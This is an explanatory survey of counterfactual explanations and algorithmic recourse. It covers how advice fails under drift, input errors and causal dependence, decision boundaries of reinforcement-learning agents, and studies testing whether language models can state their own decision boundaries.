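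The advice can still work. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio also changes randomly each quarter, with a standard deviation of 1 point. After eight quarters, the combined random change has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A 10-point cut then succeeds half the time, and she needs a 13.6-point cut for a 90% chance. If the random changes are favorable, she will have cut far more than necessary, but she can't know this in advance.

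Randomness matters even without a trend. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later. Her score is

(1 if she attended office hours) + 2 × ability − stress + sleep,

and the pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a standard normal distribution. She didn't attend office hours and scored 0, so attending would have given her exactly 1 and a pass. By the retake, her ability is the same, but her stress and sleep are not. Plečko and colleagues calculate that a student with this record who now attends office hours has a 50% chance of passing. By the same calculation, she has a 29% chance if she doesn't attend. The counterfactual correctly describes the first exam, but following it raises her chance of passing the second by only 21 points. If students are typically more stressed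 and sleep less before a retake, by one standard deviation each, her chance falls to 14% even if she attends.

De Toni and colleagues do show that advice that is optimal for a group today remains optimal for the group after any delay if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and variability stay the same over time. The change an individual needs to make can still vary, because people with unusual values tend to drift back towards the average. In the paper's one-feature example, with the trend removed and the average noise set to zero, someone with a low value needs a smaller change the longer she waits.

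### Why a safety margin doesn't cure a trend

A common way to make advice more robust is to require that it work for every input within some distance ε of the applicant's current one. With a margin of 1 point, the bank would advise a cut of 7 points instead of 6, which covers two quarters of drift. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any ε the bank chooses, some trend will eventually make the advice fail.

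The proof constructs a trend that exactly cancels the recommended change, so it doesn't show that margins fail against the trends people actually face. A margin of 4 points would have been enough in the debt example, but the bank would need a forecast to know that. With a forecast, it can prepare for the applicant's likely direction of drift instead of protecting her equally against drift in every direction.

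The applicant could also ask for new advice after the second refusal. De Toni and colleagues reject this option because following the new advice also takes time, but that is too pessimistic for this applicant, who gets 0.25 points closer to the threshold each quarter. At 39%, she would be told to cut another 4 points, which would take over five quarters and leave her about 2.7 points short. If she kept cutting at the same pace, she would reach 35% after 24 quarters, or six years, having cut 18 points in total. If her ratio drifted upwards as fast as she could cut it, she would never reach 35%.

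### Planning for a forecast

The time-aware algorithm, T-SAR, replaces the region around today's input with a forecast. It uses an estimate of the stochastic process to generate 20 possible versions of the applicant at time t + τ. It finds the version for which the current advice works worst, adjusts the advice to improve that case while keeping the change small, and repeats until the advice works for all 20. This sample can miss an unlikely future, since one with a 5% chance would be absent from all 20 versions 36% of the time.

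De Toni and colleagues tested this on simulated people, using causal models based on two real datasets and a partly artificial loan dataset. To one feature in each, they added a trend of the form

α × [a × min(0.05t, 10) + b × |sin(0.5t)|],

where a sets the size of the steady part, b the size of the seasonal part, and α, from 0 to 1, the overall strength. Existing methods lost more validity the stronger the trend was. T-SAR had to learn the process from the first 50 time steps. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked at later steps, with the best result from six versions of the existing methods for comparison.

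| Dataset | Feature with a trend | a, b | T-SAR, step 60 | Best other, step 60 | T-SAR, step 100 | Best other, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Working hours, falling | 1, 1 | 95% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| COMPAS | Prior offences, rising | 0.3, 1 | 100% | 94% | 78% | 87% |
| Loan | Income, falling | 0.5, 5 | 89% | 65% | 72% | 39% |

This comparison favors the existing methods, because nobody would know in advance which of the six versions would do best. On the loan data, the worst version was valid only 7% of the time at step 100. T-SAR averaged 72%, but its standard deviation over ten runs was 41 points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so its advice probably worked for nearly everyone in most runs and for almost no one in the others.

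T-SAR's results depended heavily on the forecast. On COMPAS, the estimated process understated the trend, and T-SAR fell behind. When the researchers gave T-SAR the true process, its advice was valid for everyone at every step on COMPAS and the loan data. The estimator was a linear function of a feature's previous value, its causes and time, so it could extend a steady rise but was poorly suited to a seasonal swing.

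A bank's forecast would presumably be less accurate than those in the simulations, where the trend followed a fixed formula. De Toni and colleagues say they couldn't fully test the method on real cases because banks rarely share records of people who reapply. T-SAR's advice also tended to require larger changes than the alternatives. On the Adult dataset, though, it required smaller ones because it involved changing only working hours, the feature with the trend.

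Advice based on a forecast describes the decision boundary poorly, as does advice that allows for retraining. If a bank tells an applicant to cut her ratio by 10 points, from 41% to 31%, she may conclude that the bank requires 31%, unless it also tells her that 4 of those points are an allowance for drift.

Some people also need longer than others to follow the same advice. If another applicant at 41% can cut only 0.375 points per quarter, the 6-point cut takes 16 quarters. Her ratio drifts up by 8 points in that time, so she ends up at 43%, worse off than when she started. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) proposes counting recommendations as fair only if they remain fair under any fixed time limit.

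Other applicants' behaviour can also cause drift. If a bank can make only a certain number of loans, each person who follows its advice makes it harder for the rest to qualify. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon (2025) uses trial and error in simulations to find advice that stays valid for a set period under this competition. Old counterfactuals can also fail if the bank updates its model as the data drift. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) kept about 99% of their counterfactuals valid in simulated data streams by repeatedly adjusting them.

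### Missing the target

People rarely carry out advice exactly. Someone told to earn $500 more may get a raise of $505 or $499.95. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022) define the invalidation rate of a counterfactual as the probability that the model refuses an applicant who carries it out with random errors. Their method, PROBE, lets the applicant choose the highest rate she will accept, then searches for a nearby counterfactual that stays within it.

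As with retraining, a counterfactual exactly on a flat boundary fails half the time. To lower the rate to r, the applicant has to go past the boundary by a distance of

s × Φ⁻¹(1 − r),

where s is the typical error in each feature and Φ⁻¹(1 − r) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability r. This is the price if she takes the shortest route. If she changes only some features, she has to divide it by the cosine of the angle between her route and the shortest one.

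Under the additive model, the refused applicant needs savings of £10,000 if her income stays the same. With errors of £1,000 in each feature, she needs £10,430 to reduce the failure rate to 35%, £11,430 for 10% and £12,600 for 1%. The first £430 of extra savings lowers the failure rate by 15 percentage points, while the last £1,170 lowers it by only 9.

PROBE uses a linear approximation for curved boundaries, and this can be badly wrong. Under the band model, the approximation gives a failure rate of 16% for savings of £11,000, half the true rate, because it ignores the band's upper edge.

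Pawelczyk and colleagues tested PROBE with a target failure rate of 35% and errors equal to a tenth of each feature's range. For a neural network on the Adult data, counterfactuals from Wachter's method failed 50% of the time and required a total change of 0.30, where 1 is the full range of one feature. PROBE lowered the failure rate to 35% but raised the total change to 1.43. ROAR, which is designed to handle shifts in a model's weights, almost never failed, but its counterfactuals required a total change of 19.8. The dataset has only 14 attributes, so some of those counterfactuals probably required values that nobody has.

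PROBE's main advantage is that applicants can choose their own level of risk. It also found valid advice for at least 99% of people in every test, whereas ROAR did so for only 6% with a neural network on one credit dataset. The researchers emphasise that PROBE's advice requires smaller changes than ROAR's, but that is to be expected, because PROBE's advice fails a third of the time and ROAR's almost never does.

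### Mistakes in the original record

Advice can also fail because the bank had the wrong input. If the applicant's savings are £3,500, not the £4,000 in her record, adding £6,000 leaves her £500 short. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, call advice adversarially robust if it works for every input within a distance ε of the recorded one. This definition allows no failures within that distance, unlike PROBE's invalidation rate.

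They prove that the advice requiring the least effort is never robust in this sense, however small ε is. Following it takes her exactly to the boundary, so some tiny error in the record will put her on the wrong side. The proof assumes that larger changes take more effort and that she can make any change partially.

For a linear model with independent features, robust advice is the same as ordinary advice with the threshold raised by

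ε × (length of the weight vector).

The additive model's weight vector, (1, 2), has a length of 2.24, so to allow for any error of up to £1,000, the bank would calculate its advice with a threshold of 52.24 instead of 50. The applicant would then need savings of £11,120. Under the band model, no advice is robust to errors larger than £1,000.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then tested ordinary advice on five datasets. They found that worst-case errors, which move the input directly toward the decision boundary, could invalidate the advice at sizes between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation. In the Adult data, where ages have a standard deviation of 13.6 years, those two sizes would be equivalent to getting someone's age wrong by 50 days and by seven minutes.

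Their robust method worked for linear models at every level of error they tried, with almost no unnecessary margin. For neural networks, it worked against errors of up to a hundredth of a standard deviation, but some of the advice failed at a tenth or more. The method has to search for the worst possible error, and with a neural network the search can miss it, so the advice isn't guaranteed to be robust even though the definition of robustness is strict.

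Robust advice requires applicants to do more to allow for uncertainty in their records. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the bank share this burden by training its model to behave more linearly near real cases and to rely less on features that people can't change. Training the model this way made robust advice available to many more people. It lowered accuracy by up to 3% on two of the datasets and not at all on the other three.

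### When one change moves other features

A counterfactual that changes only one feature keeps the others fixed, but acting on it may change them too. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that approves a loan when salary + 5 × bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her total is $200,000. If the two features were independent, she would need a raise of $25,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, which is enough for approval, so the counterfactual raise is 2.5 times what she needs.

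Dependence can also make the advice too weak. Plečko and colleagues consider a bank that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. The applicant's income is 1 and her spending is 0.5, so a counterfactual with fixed spending raises her income by 0.5. If her spending rises by α for each unit of extra income, she actually needs

0.5 / (1 − α).

With α = 0.5, the raise needed is twice the recommended one, and with α = 0.8 it is five times as large. If α is 1 or more, no raise will be enough.

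Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features listed in a counterfactual is certain to produce that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. Otherwise, someone acting on the explanation would have to keep the affected features fixed, which may be difficult or impossible.

A feature that the model ignores can therefore still help someone get a loan. The band model gives income no weight, and an explanation that says so is correct. But if the refused applicant saves 30% of any raise, earning £20,000 more will increase her savings from £4,000 to £10,000, and the bank will approve her. A raise of more than about £26,700 will take her savings past £12,000, and the bank will refuse her again. The decision boundary shows which combinations of features the bank approves, but not which actions will get her to one of them.

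The bank needs a causal model to recommend actions, but its data may not be enough to identify one. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings may reduce her debt, or whose debt may prevent her from saving. Both causal models fit the data equally well, but the easiest action under each fails under the other. A slightly harder action that sets both savings and debt works under either model.

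Often no action within the effort limit works under every causal model that fits the data, so Li and colleagues also tried requiring success under only some of those models. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, this increased the number who received advice from 341 to 436. But the number for whom the advice worked fell from 251 to 184, so the success rate dropped from 74% to 42%. The looser requirement let the search choose actions that took less effort, and more of these failed under the true causal model.

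Records of people before and after they follow advice would help show which actions work. Plečko and colleagues show how to estimate the effects of advice from such records, even if people's circumstances differ systematically the second time, as with the more stressful retake. A bank could start collecting these records as soon as it gives advice. But they would cover only people it had refused, and those who reapply may be the ones for whom the advice worked.

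## Decision boundaries of agents that act over time

An agent such as a warehouse robot, or a program that recommends treatment for a patient, makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situation the agent faces next. A loan model's decision on one application, by contrast, doesn't change the next applicant's savings. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy has decision boundaries too, but crossing one has longer-lasting effects because it changes which states the agent meets afterward.

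### Where the preferred action switches

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards.

Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, defines the boundary for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The region of an action a is

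R_a = {s : π(s) = a},

where π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s. The boundary between two actions consists of the points that lie in or at the edge of both regions. Pokou argues that, for sufficiently regular problems, this geometry is enough to reconstruct the whole policy.

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses before each trip whether to deliver another parcel or recharge. It recharges if its charge, in per cent, is below 20 + d/10, where d is the distance to the charger in metres. The decision boundary is a straight line on a chart of charge against distance, from 20% at the charger to 40% at 200 metres. If two robots are 100 metres from the charger, one with 31% charge and the other with 29%, the first delivers another parcel and the second recharges. By their next decisions, the first is elsewhere in the warehouse with less charge than before, and the second has a full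 battery.

The boundary therefore affects which states the robot encounters. If a trip uses at most 10 points of charge, the robot never has to choose with less than 10% left, so its records don't show what the policy would do there. If engineers lower the boundary by 8 points, the robot will sometimes have to choose with as little as 2%. An agent's policy thus helps determine which part of the boundary real cases reach, whereas with loans that depends on who applies.

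A flipped decision may matter less to an agent than to a loan applicant, though. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures closeness to the boundary by a margin in action values. An action's value is the expected total reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. If these values vary smoothly, the two best actions are equally good on the boundary of an optimal policy, so the agent loses almost nothing by choosing the other one near it. But a trained agent's boundary may be in the wrong place, and then a slight change in the state can lead to a much worse action.

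### Policies that choose at random

Many trained agents choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose that 100 metres from the charger, the robot recharges with probability

1 / (1 + e^((charge − 30)/5)).

The robot then recharges 73% of the time at a charge of 25%, 50% of the time at 30% and 27% of the time at 35%. Its decision doesn't switch at any single charge, so someone has to choose a contour, a line on the chart along which the probability stays the same, to stand for the boundary. The more likely action changes at the 50% contour, but the statement "with a charge of 29%, the robot would have recharged" would be false 45% of the time. Small probabilities also add up over several decisions, so a robot that makes five choices at a charge of about 35% has a 79% chance of recharging at least once.

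An explanation can also change the policy instead of the state. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, which searches for the smallest change to a policy that would reach a target level of performance. The target can also be another measure of behaviour, such as a driving agent's collision score. To reduce that score from 0.7 to 0.1, the agent might need to slow down more often when a vehicle is close ahead, with its other choices almost unchanged. The search can find different, equally small changes from different starting points. Because the changed policy isn't the one the agent has, the result shows which choices affect performance but not where the agent's current decision boundaries lie.

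### Checking every nearby state

On a grid, no state lies between two neighbouring ones, so finding the decision boundary means finding neighbouring states with different actions. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this by running the policy on every relevant state.

Their main example is Taxi, a standard test for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. A taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger and take her to her destination. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (one of four landmarks or inside the taxi) and her destination. The distance between two states is

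difference in row + difference in column + 1 if the passenger's location differs + 1 if the destination differs.

Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1. The search starts from the state whose action needs explaining and runs the policy on each neighbour. If the action is the same as in the starting state, the neighbour joins the "robustness region", and the search goes on to its neighbours. If the action is different, the search records the neighbour as a counterfactual and does not continue from it. The search works outwards one layer at a time, so the first counterfactuals it finds are provably the closest.

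The resulting stability region can have any shape, whereas an explanation card uses a box. Elashkin and Grumberg claim 100% fidelity, which is true in the sense that every state in the answer comes with the policy's actual action. The method requires a deterministic policy and a list of discrete features. The region leaves out any separate group of states with the same action, so it doesn't map the whole boundary. The distance measure also treats moving the passenger across the whole map as no larger a change than moving the taxi one square.

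The experiments compared agents at different stages of training.

| Situation | Training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is where the passenger is waiting | None | Drive north into a wall | 9 |
| | Half | Pick up | 3 |
| | Full | Pick up | 3 |
| Taxi has to drive south to the passenger | Half | Drive north | 1 |
| | Full | Drive south | 125 |

Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the region for actions that require precision and enlarges it for general navigation. This makes sense, since a pick-up works only where the passenger is, but the table covers only two situations. Size alone is also a poor measure of quality, because the untrained agent's region in the first situation was three times as large as the trained agent's.

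The three pick-up states differ only in the destination. The fourth possible destination is presumably the landmark where the passenger is already waiting. Such a trip never occurs in the game, so only 404 of its 500 states are reachable, but the search also checks the other 96. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their regions contain hypothetical states that the agent may never reach.

In a second test, an agent had to cross an empty room. In one state, its decision to move forward had a region of 16 states, and in another only 2. The researchers call the second decision brittle. It is sensitive to small changes, but an empty room often has several equally good routes, so a different action might work just as well. More worryingly, in some states the agent would steer into a wall if it faced another way, a flaw that standard evaluation had missed.

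### Counterfactuals that the agent can reach

Two states can differ in only one feature and still be many actions apart. In *RACCER* (2023), Gajcin and Dusparic therefore search for sequences of actions that lead from the current state to one where the agent would choose the target action, and score each sequence on three properties.

Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, and fewer is better. Fidelity is how likely the agent would be to take those actions under its own policy. If an agent strongly prefers a blue key to a red one, "it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is a poor guide to its behaviour. Stochastic certainty is the chance that the agent still chooses the target action at the end of the sequence. For example, if a sequence takes four steps, and each step has a 5% chance of a tree growing in the agent's line of fire, the agent will have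 a clear shot at the end 81% of the time.

RACCER estimates this chance by running each sequence ten times in a simulator. That is a small sample, since a sequence that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of succeeding in all ten runs. A tree search expands the most promising sequences, discards those that don't end with the target action, and returns the best of the rest.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back, and in the other it has to cross a slippery frozen lake. They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a generative model to turn the current state into a similar one where the agent would choose the target action.

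| | Dragon, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon, RACCER | Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an answer | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Answers that are valid | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Answers that obey the game's rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RACCER's answers are always valid because it discards invalid ones. Even if unanswered cases count as failures, it still does better, with 75% against 58% in the dragon game and 81% against 46% on the lake. On average, the agent chose the target action on arrival about 82% of the time in the dragon game and 92% on the lake.

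In 80 of the 123 unanswered dragon cases, the answer was missing because a well-trained agent would never choose the target action from then on. A search like STACHE's might still find a state where the agent would choose that action, but the agent would never reach that state. An auditor checking for faulty inputs would therefore need to distinguish between cases with no counterfactual and cases with no reachable one.

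A reachable counterfactual also gives less information about the boundary. Between the original state and the counterfactual, the agent may have moved, a tree may have grown and a wall may have disappeared, and the explanation doesn't show which change mattered. Since RACCER favours actions that the agent would take anyway, its answer to "why didn't it shoot?" may only be a prediction that the agent will shoot after moving two squares to the left.

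### A bike-sharing network

Researchers had tested most of these methods only on grid worlds and Atari games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applied four of them to a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. (A self-adaptive system adjusts its behaviour as conditions change.) The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

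An exhaustive search would be difficult here. If every feature were a whole number and each step raised or lowered one feature by one, there would be 76 states one step away, 2,888 two steps away and 73,188 three steps away.

The four methods were GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER and two faster variants of RACCER. One variant looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and the other looks for past actions that would have done so. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 of 100 selected states. GANterfactual-RL needed about 16 hours of training and then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond, but only 82% of them were plausible. The RACCER methods needed no training and took 35 to 191 seconds per counterfactual, and all of their counterfactuals were plausible. The plausibility test was fairly lenient. It checked three rules, including that a station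 can't hold more bikes than its capacity.

The 99% success rate comes from a lenient test, because any different action counted as a success. The agent chooses a source, a destination and a number of bikes, so moving seven bikes instead of six was enough. Someone asking why the bikes went to one station rather than another has a particular foil in mind, and the study didn't test whether the methods could find it.

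The explanations also changed many features. The original RACCER changed 31% of the 38 features on average, or about 12, and GANterfactual-RL changed 69%, or about 26. An operator would struggle to work out which of those changes mattered. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on users. The RACCER methods require a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, which isn't possible with a real bike network.

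### Would other actions have led to a better outcome?

After a failure, people often want to know which of the agent's actions was responsible. A counterfactual for this question changes the actions but keeps the circumstances fixed, including chance events.

Suppose that 50% of patients with a certain condition die on a low dose of a drug and 30% die on a high dose. A patient received the low dose and died. The death rates alone don't determine whether the high dose would have saved her, because they fit more than one causal model. If everyone who would die on the high dose would also die on the low one, the high dose would have saved 20 of every 50 patients who die on the low dose, or 40%. If the two groups don't overlap, it would have saved all 50.

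*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates limits that hold for every causal model that fits the data and satisfies two assumptions. The first is that a different action can change the outcome only if it raises the probability of the new outcome relative to that of the observed one. The second is that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely. The limits also allow for errors in the estimated probabilities. For this patient, the formulas give these results.

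| Death rates | Assumptions | Chance that the high dose would have saved her |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | None | 40% to 100% |
| Known exactly | Both | 40% to 70% |
| Known to within 5 points | Both | 22% to 75% |
| Known to within 10 points | Both | 0% to 80% |

An assumption, rather than anything known about patients, lowers the upper limit from 100% to 70%. An error of 10 points in each death rate is enough for the true rate to be 40% on both doses, in which case the high dose would have made no difference.

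Lally and colleagues calculate these limits at every step in a series of decisions. To test the results, they recorded a poor policy in a grid world and calculated how much reward an optimal policy would have collected under the same circumstances. The correct average reward was 333.

| Data used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded paths | 183 | 398 |
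| 100,000 recorded paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 recorded paths | 241 | 389 |
| None needed (true probabilities known) | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the limits closer together, but a gap of 138 remains even when the probabilities are known exactly. That gap comes from uncertainty about the causal model, and more records of the same kind can't close it.

The method then searches for the fewest action changes that guarantee a chosen expected reward in the worst case within these limits. For one path that ended in a fire, changing a single action avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of them reached the goal. When two actions were changed, over 60% of the paths reached the goal. Which action was "responsible" therefore depends on whether the foil is avoiding the fire or completing the task.

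Many earlier methods assume one particular causal model, Gumbel-max, which gives a single answer instead of a range. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many actions had to change. When Lally and colleagues evaluated each method's policy under the worst-case causal model, the Gumbel-max policy averaged a reward of −4.8 on the frozen lake, while theirs averaged 34.6. Their method was also faster, taking 10 seconds on an aircraft navigation task compared with 293 for Gumbel-max.

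The method requires a finite set of fully observable states, and it assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes. Doctors' records often violate this assumption, because doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look worse. Most of the tests used 100,000 simulated paths, more than many hospitals could supply for one illness. The results concern which actions affected the outcome, not which states would have led the policy to choose those actions.

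### Goals and expected consequences

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that state features alone can't fully explain an agent's action, which may also depend on its current goal, the relative importance of its objectives, unexpected events or social rules. In their example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi wonders why it is taking a longer route. The taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to drop off the current passenger first. They accept that state features are enough for simple, deterministic tasks with one goal and one objective.

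The objection is weaker if the goal is a feature of the state. In Taxi, the destination is such a feature, so STACHE can change it like any other. If the designers of the self-driving taxi include its next stop in the state, the detour has an ordinary counterfactual. If a policy is deterministic and depends only on the state, its boundary completely describes when it would act differently.

The explanation can still omit something that the policy uses, such as its memory of earlier events. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) avoids this for robots that run on behaviour trees, which are structured sets of checks and commands. The causal model it builds from the tree includes earlier states and decisions. In one example, a robot running memory exercises ends a task after a wrong answer, and a carer asks why it didn't repeat the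 sequence instead. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. This gives a point on each side of the boundary, and the carer can then ask what had raised the frustration level.

The objection is strongest when someone wants to know why the boundary is where it is. Suppose two robots take the long aisle whenever a forklift is in the short one. One does so to avoid a collision and the other because forklifts slow it down. "Without the forklift, it would have taken the short aisle" is true of both. But if the warehouse buys faster forklifts and retrains the robots, the second may go back to the short aisle while the first keeps taking the long one. The counterfactual describes the current policy correctly but doesn't help predict how retraining will change it.

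A single action may also be too small a unit to explain. As Gajcin and Dusparic point out, a passenger is more likely to ask about the route than about a slight turn of the steering wheel. A change that alters one action may leave the overall plan the same.

Some agents have explicit goals that an explanation can cite. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studies programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. The full explanation lists six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The answer to "why your own card rather than someone else's?" needs only two: the agent had its own card and prefers to use it. These reasons come directly from the program. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no such explicit goals, so someone would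 have to infer them and could get them wrong.

### Do explanations help people to predict agents?

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER's explanations of the dragon game on 121 people. Participants saw an agent's action in ten states, with counterfactuals for each, and then predicted its action in ten new ones. Those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. Both groups received counterfactuals, so the study doesn't show whether either kind improves predictions compared with no counterfactuals.

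Participants also had to choose between two agents, one that saved costs and one that saved time. They picked the right one 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Knowing a few points where an agent's action changes apparently did little to help people recognise its goal.

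Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared a maze-solving agent's whole policy with another policy that participants had memorised. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every state. The contrastive version gave the action only where the two policies differed, and otherwise referred participants to the policy they already knew.

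The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded the 36 who failed the practice questions. The rest predicted the agent's moves with trees of two sizes. When the contrastive tree was large, people answered faster with the complete one, whatever its size. When the complete tree was small, they found it easier than the contrastive one. Even when the contrastive tree was much smaller than the complete one, it had no significant advantage, perhaps because recalling the other policy took extra effort. This result is about predicting an agent's behaviour in general, and doesn't show that a counterfactual is a bad answer to a question about one action.

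*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) studied teams of agents on search-and-rescue tasks and found that people answered more prediction questions correctly with a new kind of explanation than with a baseline. The researchers attribute this to the new explanation listing both certain and uncertain conditions for a task, while the baseline covered each agent separately.

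Winikoff measured trust instead of prediction. The 104 participants left after exclusions had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median scores on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got no explanation.

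Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. Winikoff suggests that some of the foils may not have matched what people had expected. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Some readers may have had a different question in mind. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

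## Language models describing their own decision boundaries

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring formula with a large language model such as GPT or Claude, which learns from text and answers in ordinary language. The model recommends refusing the applicant. When a loan officer asks what would have changed its recommendation, it replies that it would have recommended approval if the applicant had £10,000 in savings.

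This reply looks like any other counterfactual, but the model didn't find it by testing altered applications. The reply is a prediction of how the model would decide another case, and it may be wrong.

The loan officer can check the reply by submitting the altered application in a new conversation. Asking again in the old one would be a poor test, because the model's earlier statement that £10,000 is enough would influence its answer.

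### Three boundaries mapped in full

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check on tasks small enough that they could map the whole boundary. They built three datasets that contain every combination of a few features.

| Question | Features | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age, education | 1,920 |
| Is this house worth more than $1.5 million? | Floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 |
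| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 |

They gave every case to seven models from 2024 and early 2025: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model's answers form a complete map of its decisions, so the researchers could look up whether a proposed change flipped the decision and find the smallest change that did. The test compares each model only with itself, so the models did not need to be right about real incomes or house prices.

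After each decision, the researchers asked for a counterfactual in one of two ways. One prompt simply told the model to revise the case so that its answer would have been the other one. The other asked for the smallest such change, one that would land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to measure distance:

distance = average over all features of (size of the change / full range of the feature).

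Ages in the income data run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. Adding 20 years to someone's age and leaving their education alone is therefore a change of 20/79 in one feature and 0 in the other, which gives a distance of 0.127. To see how far a valid counterfactual overshoots, the researchers calculated

excess distance = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the closest counterfactual.

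If five extra years would have flipped the decision, the closest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.032 and the excess is 0.095.

### Too far or not far enough

The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Data | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exactly the closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
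| | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models could make a change of any size, their counterfactuals nearly always flipped the decision but went far past the boundary. On the income data, the excess was equivalent to changing a person's age by about 20 years more than needed. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. All of o3's answers about houses were valid, but a reader could learn from them only that the boundary lies somewhere between the original house and a very large one.

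When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models made changes that were too small. Average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored highest on that data, at 67%, while both versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored about 10%. On house prices, o3 scored highest, at 40%. No model found the exact closest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

These failures are more harmful than overshooting. A counterfactual that goes too far is still true, but an invalid one leads the applicant to expect approval when the model would refuse her.

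The minority of small changes that did work were very accurate, with an excess distance equivalent to about three years of age on the income data. About half or more were exactly the closest counterfactual. Part of this accuracy comes from selection, because a model that always makes a slight change will succeed whenever the case starts next to the boundary, and excess distance includes only the changes that worked.

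### Why the small changes fail

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models lack a stable boundary to describe because their decisions depend on how the question is worded. They had o3 write 50 versions of the income question, then gave them all to Llama 3.3 70B at a setting that makes its answers more variable. The decisions varied only in a narrow strip around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed did so under every wording. This is strong evidence of a stable boundary for one model on one dataset, but the other six models could have less stable boundaries.

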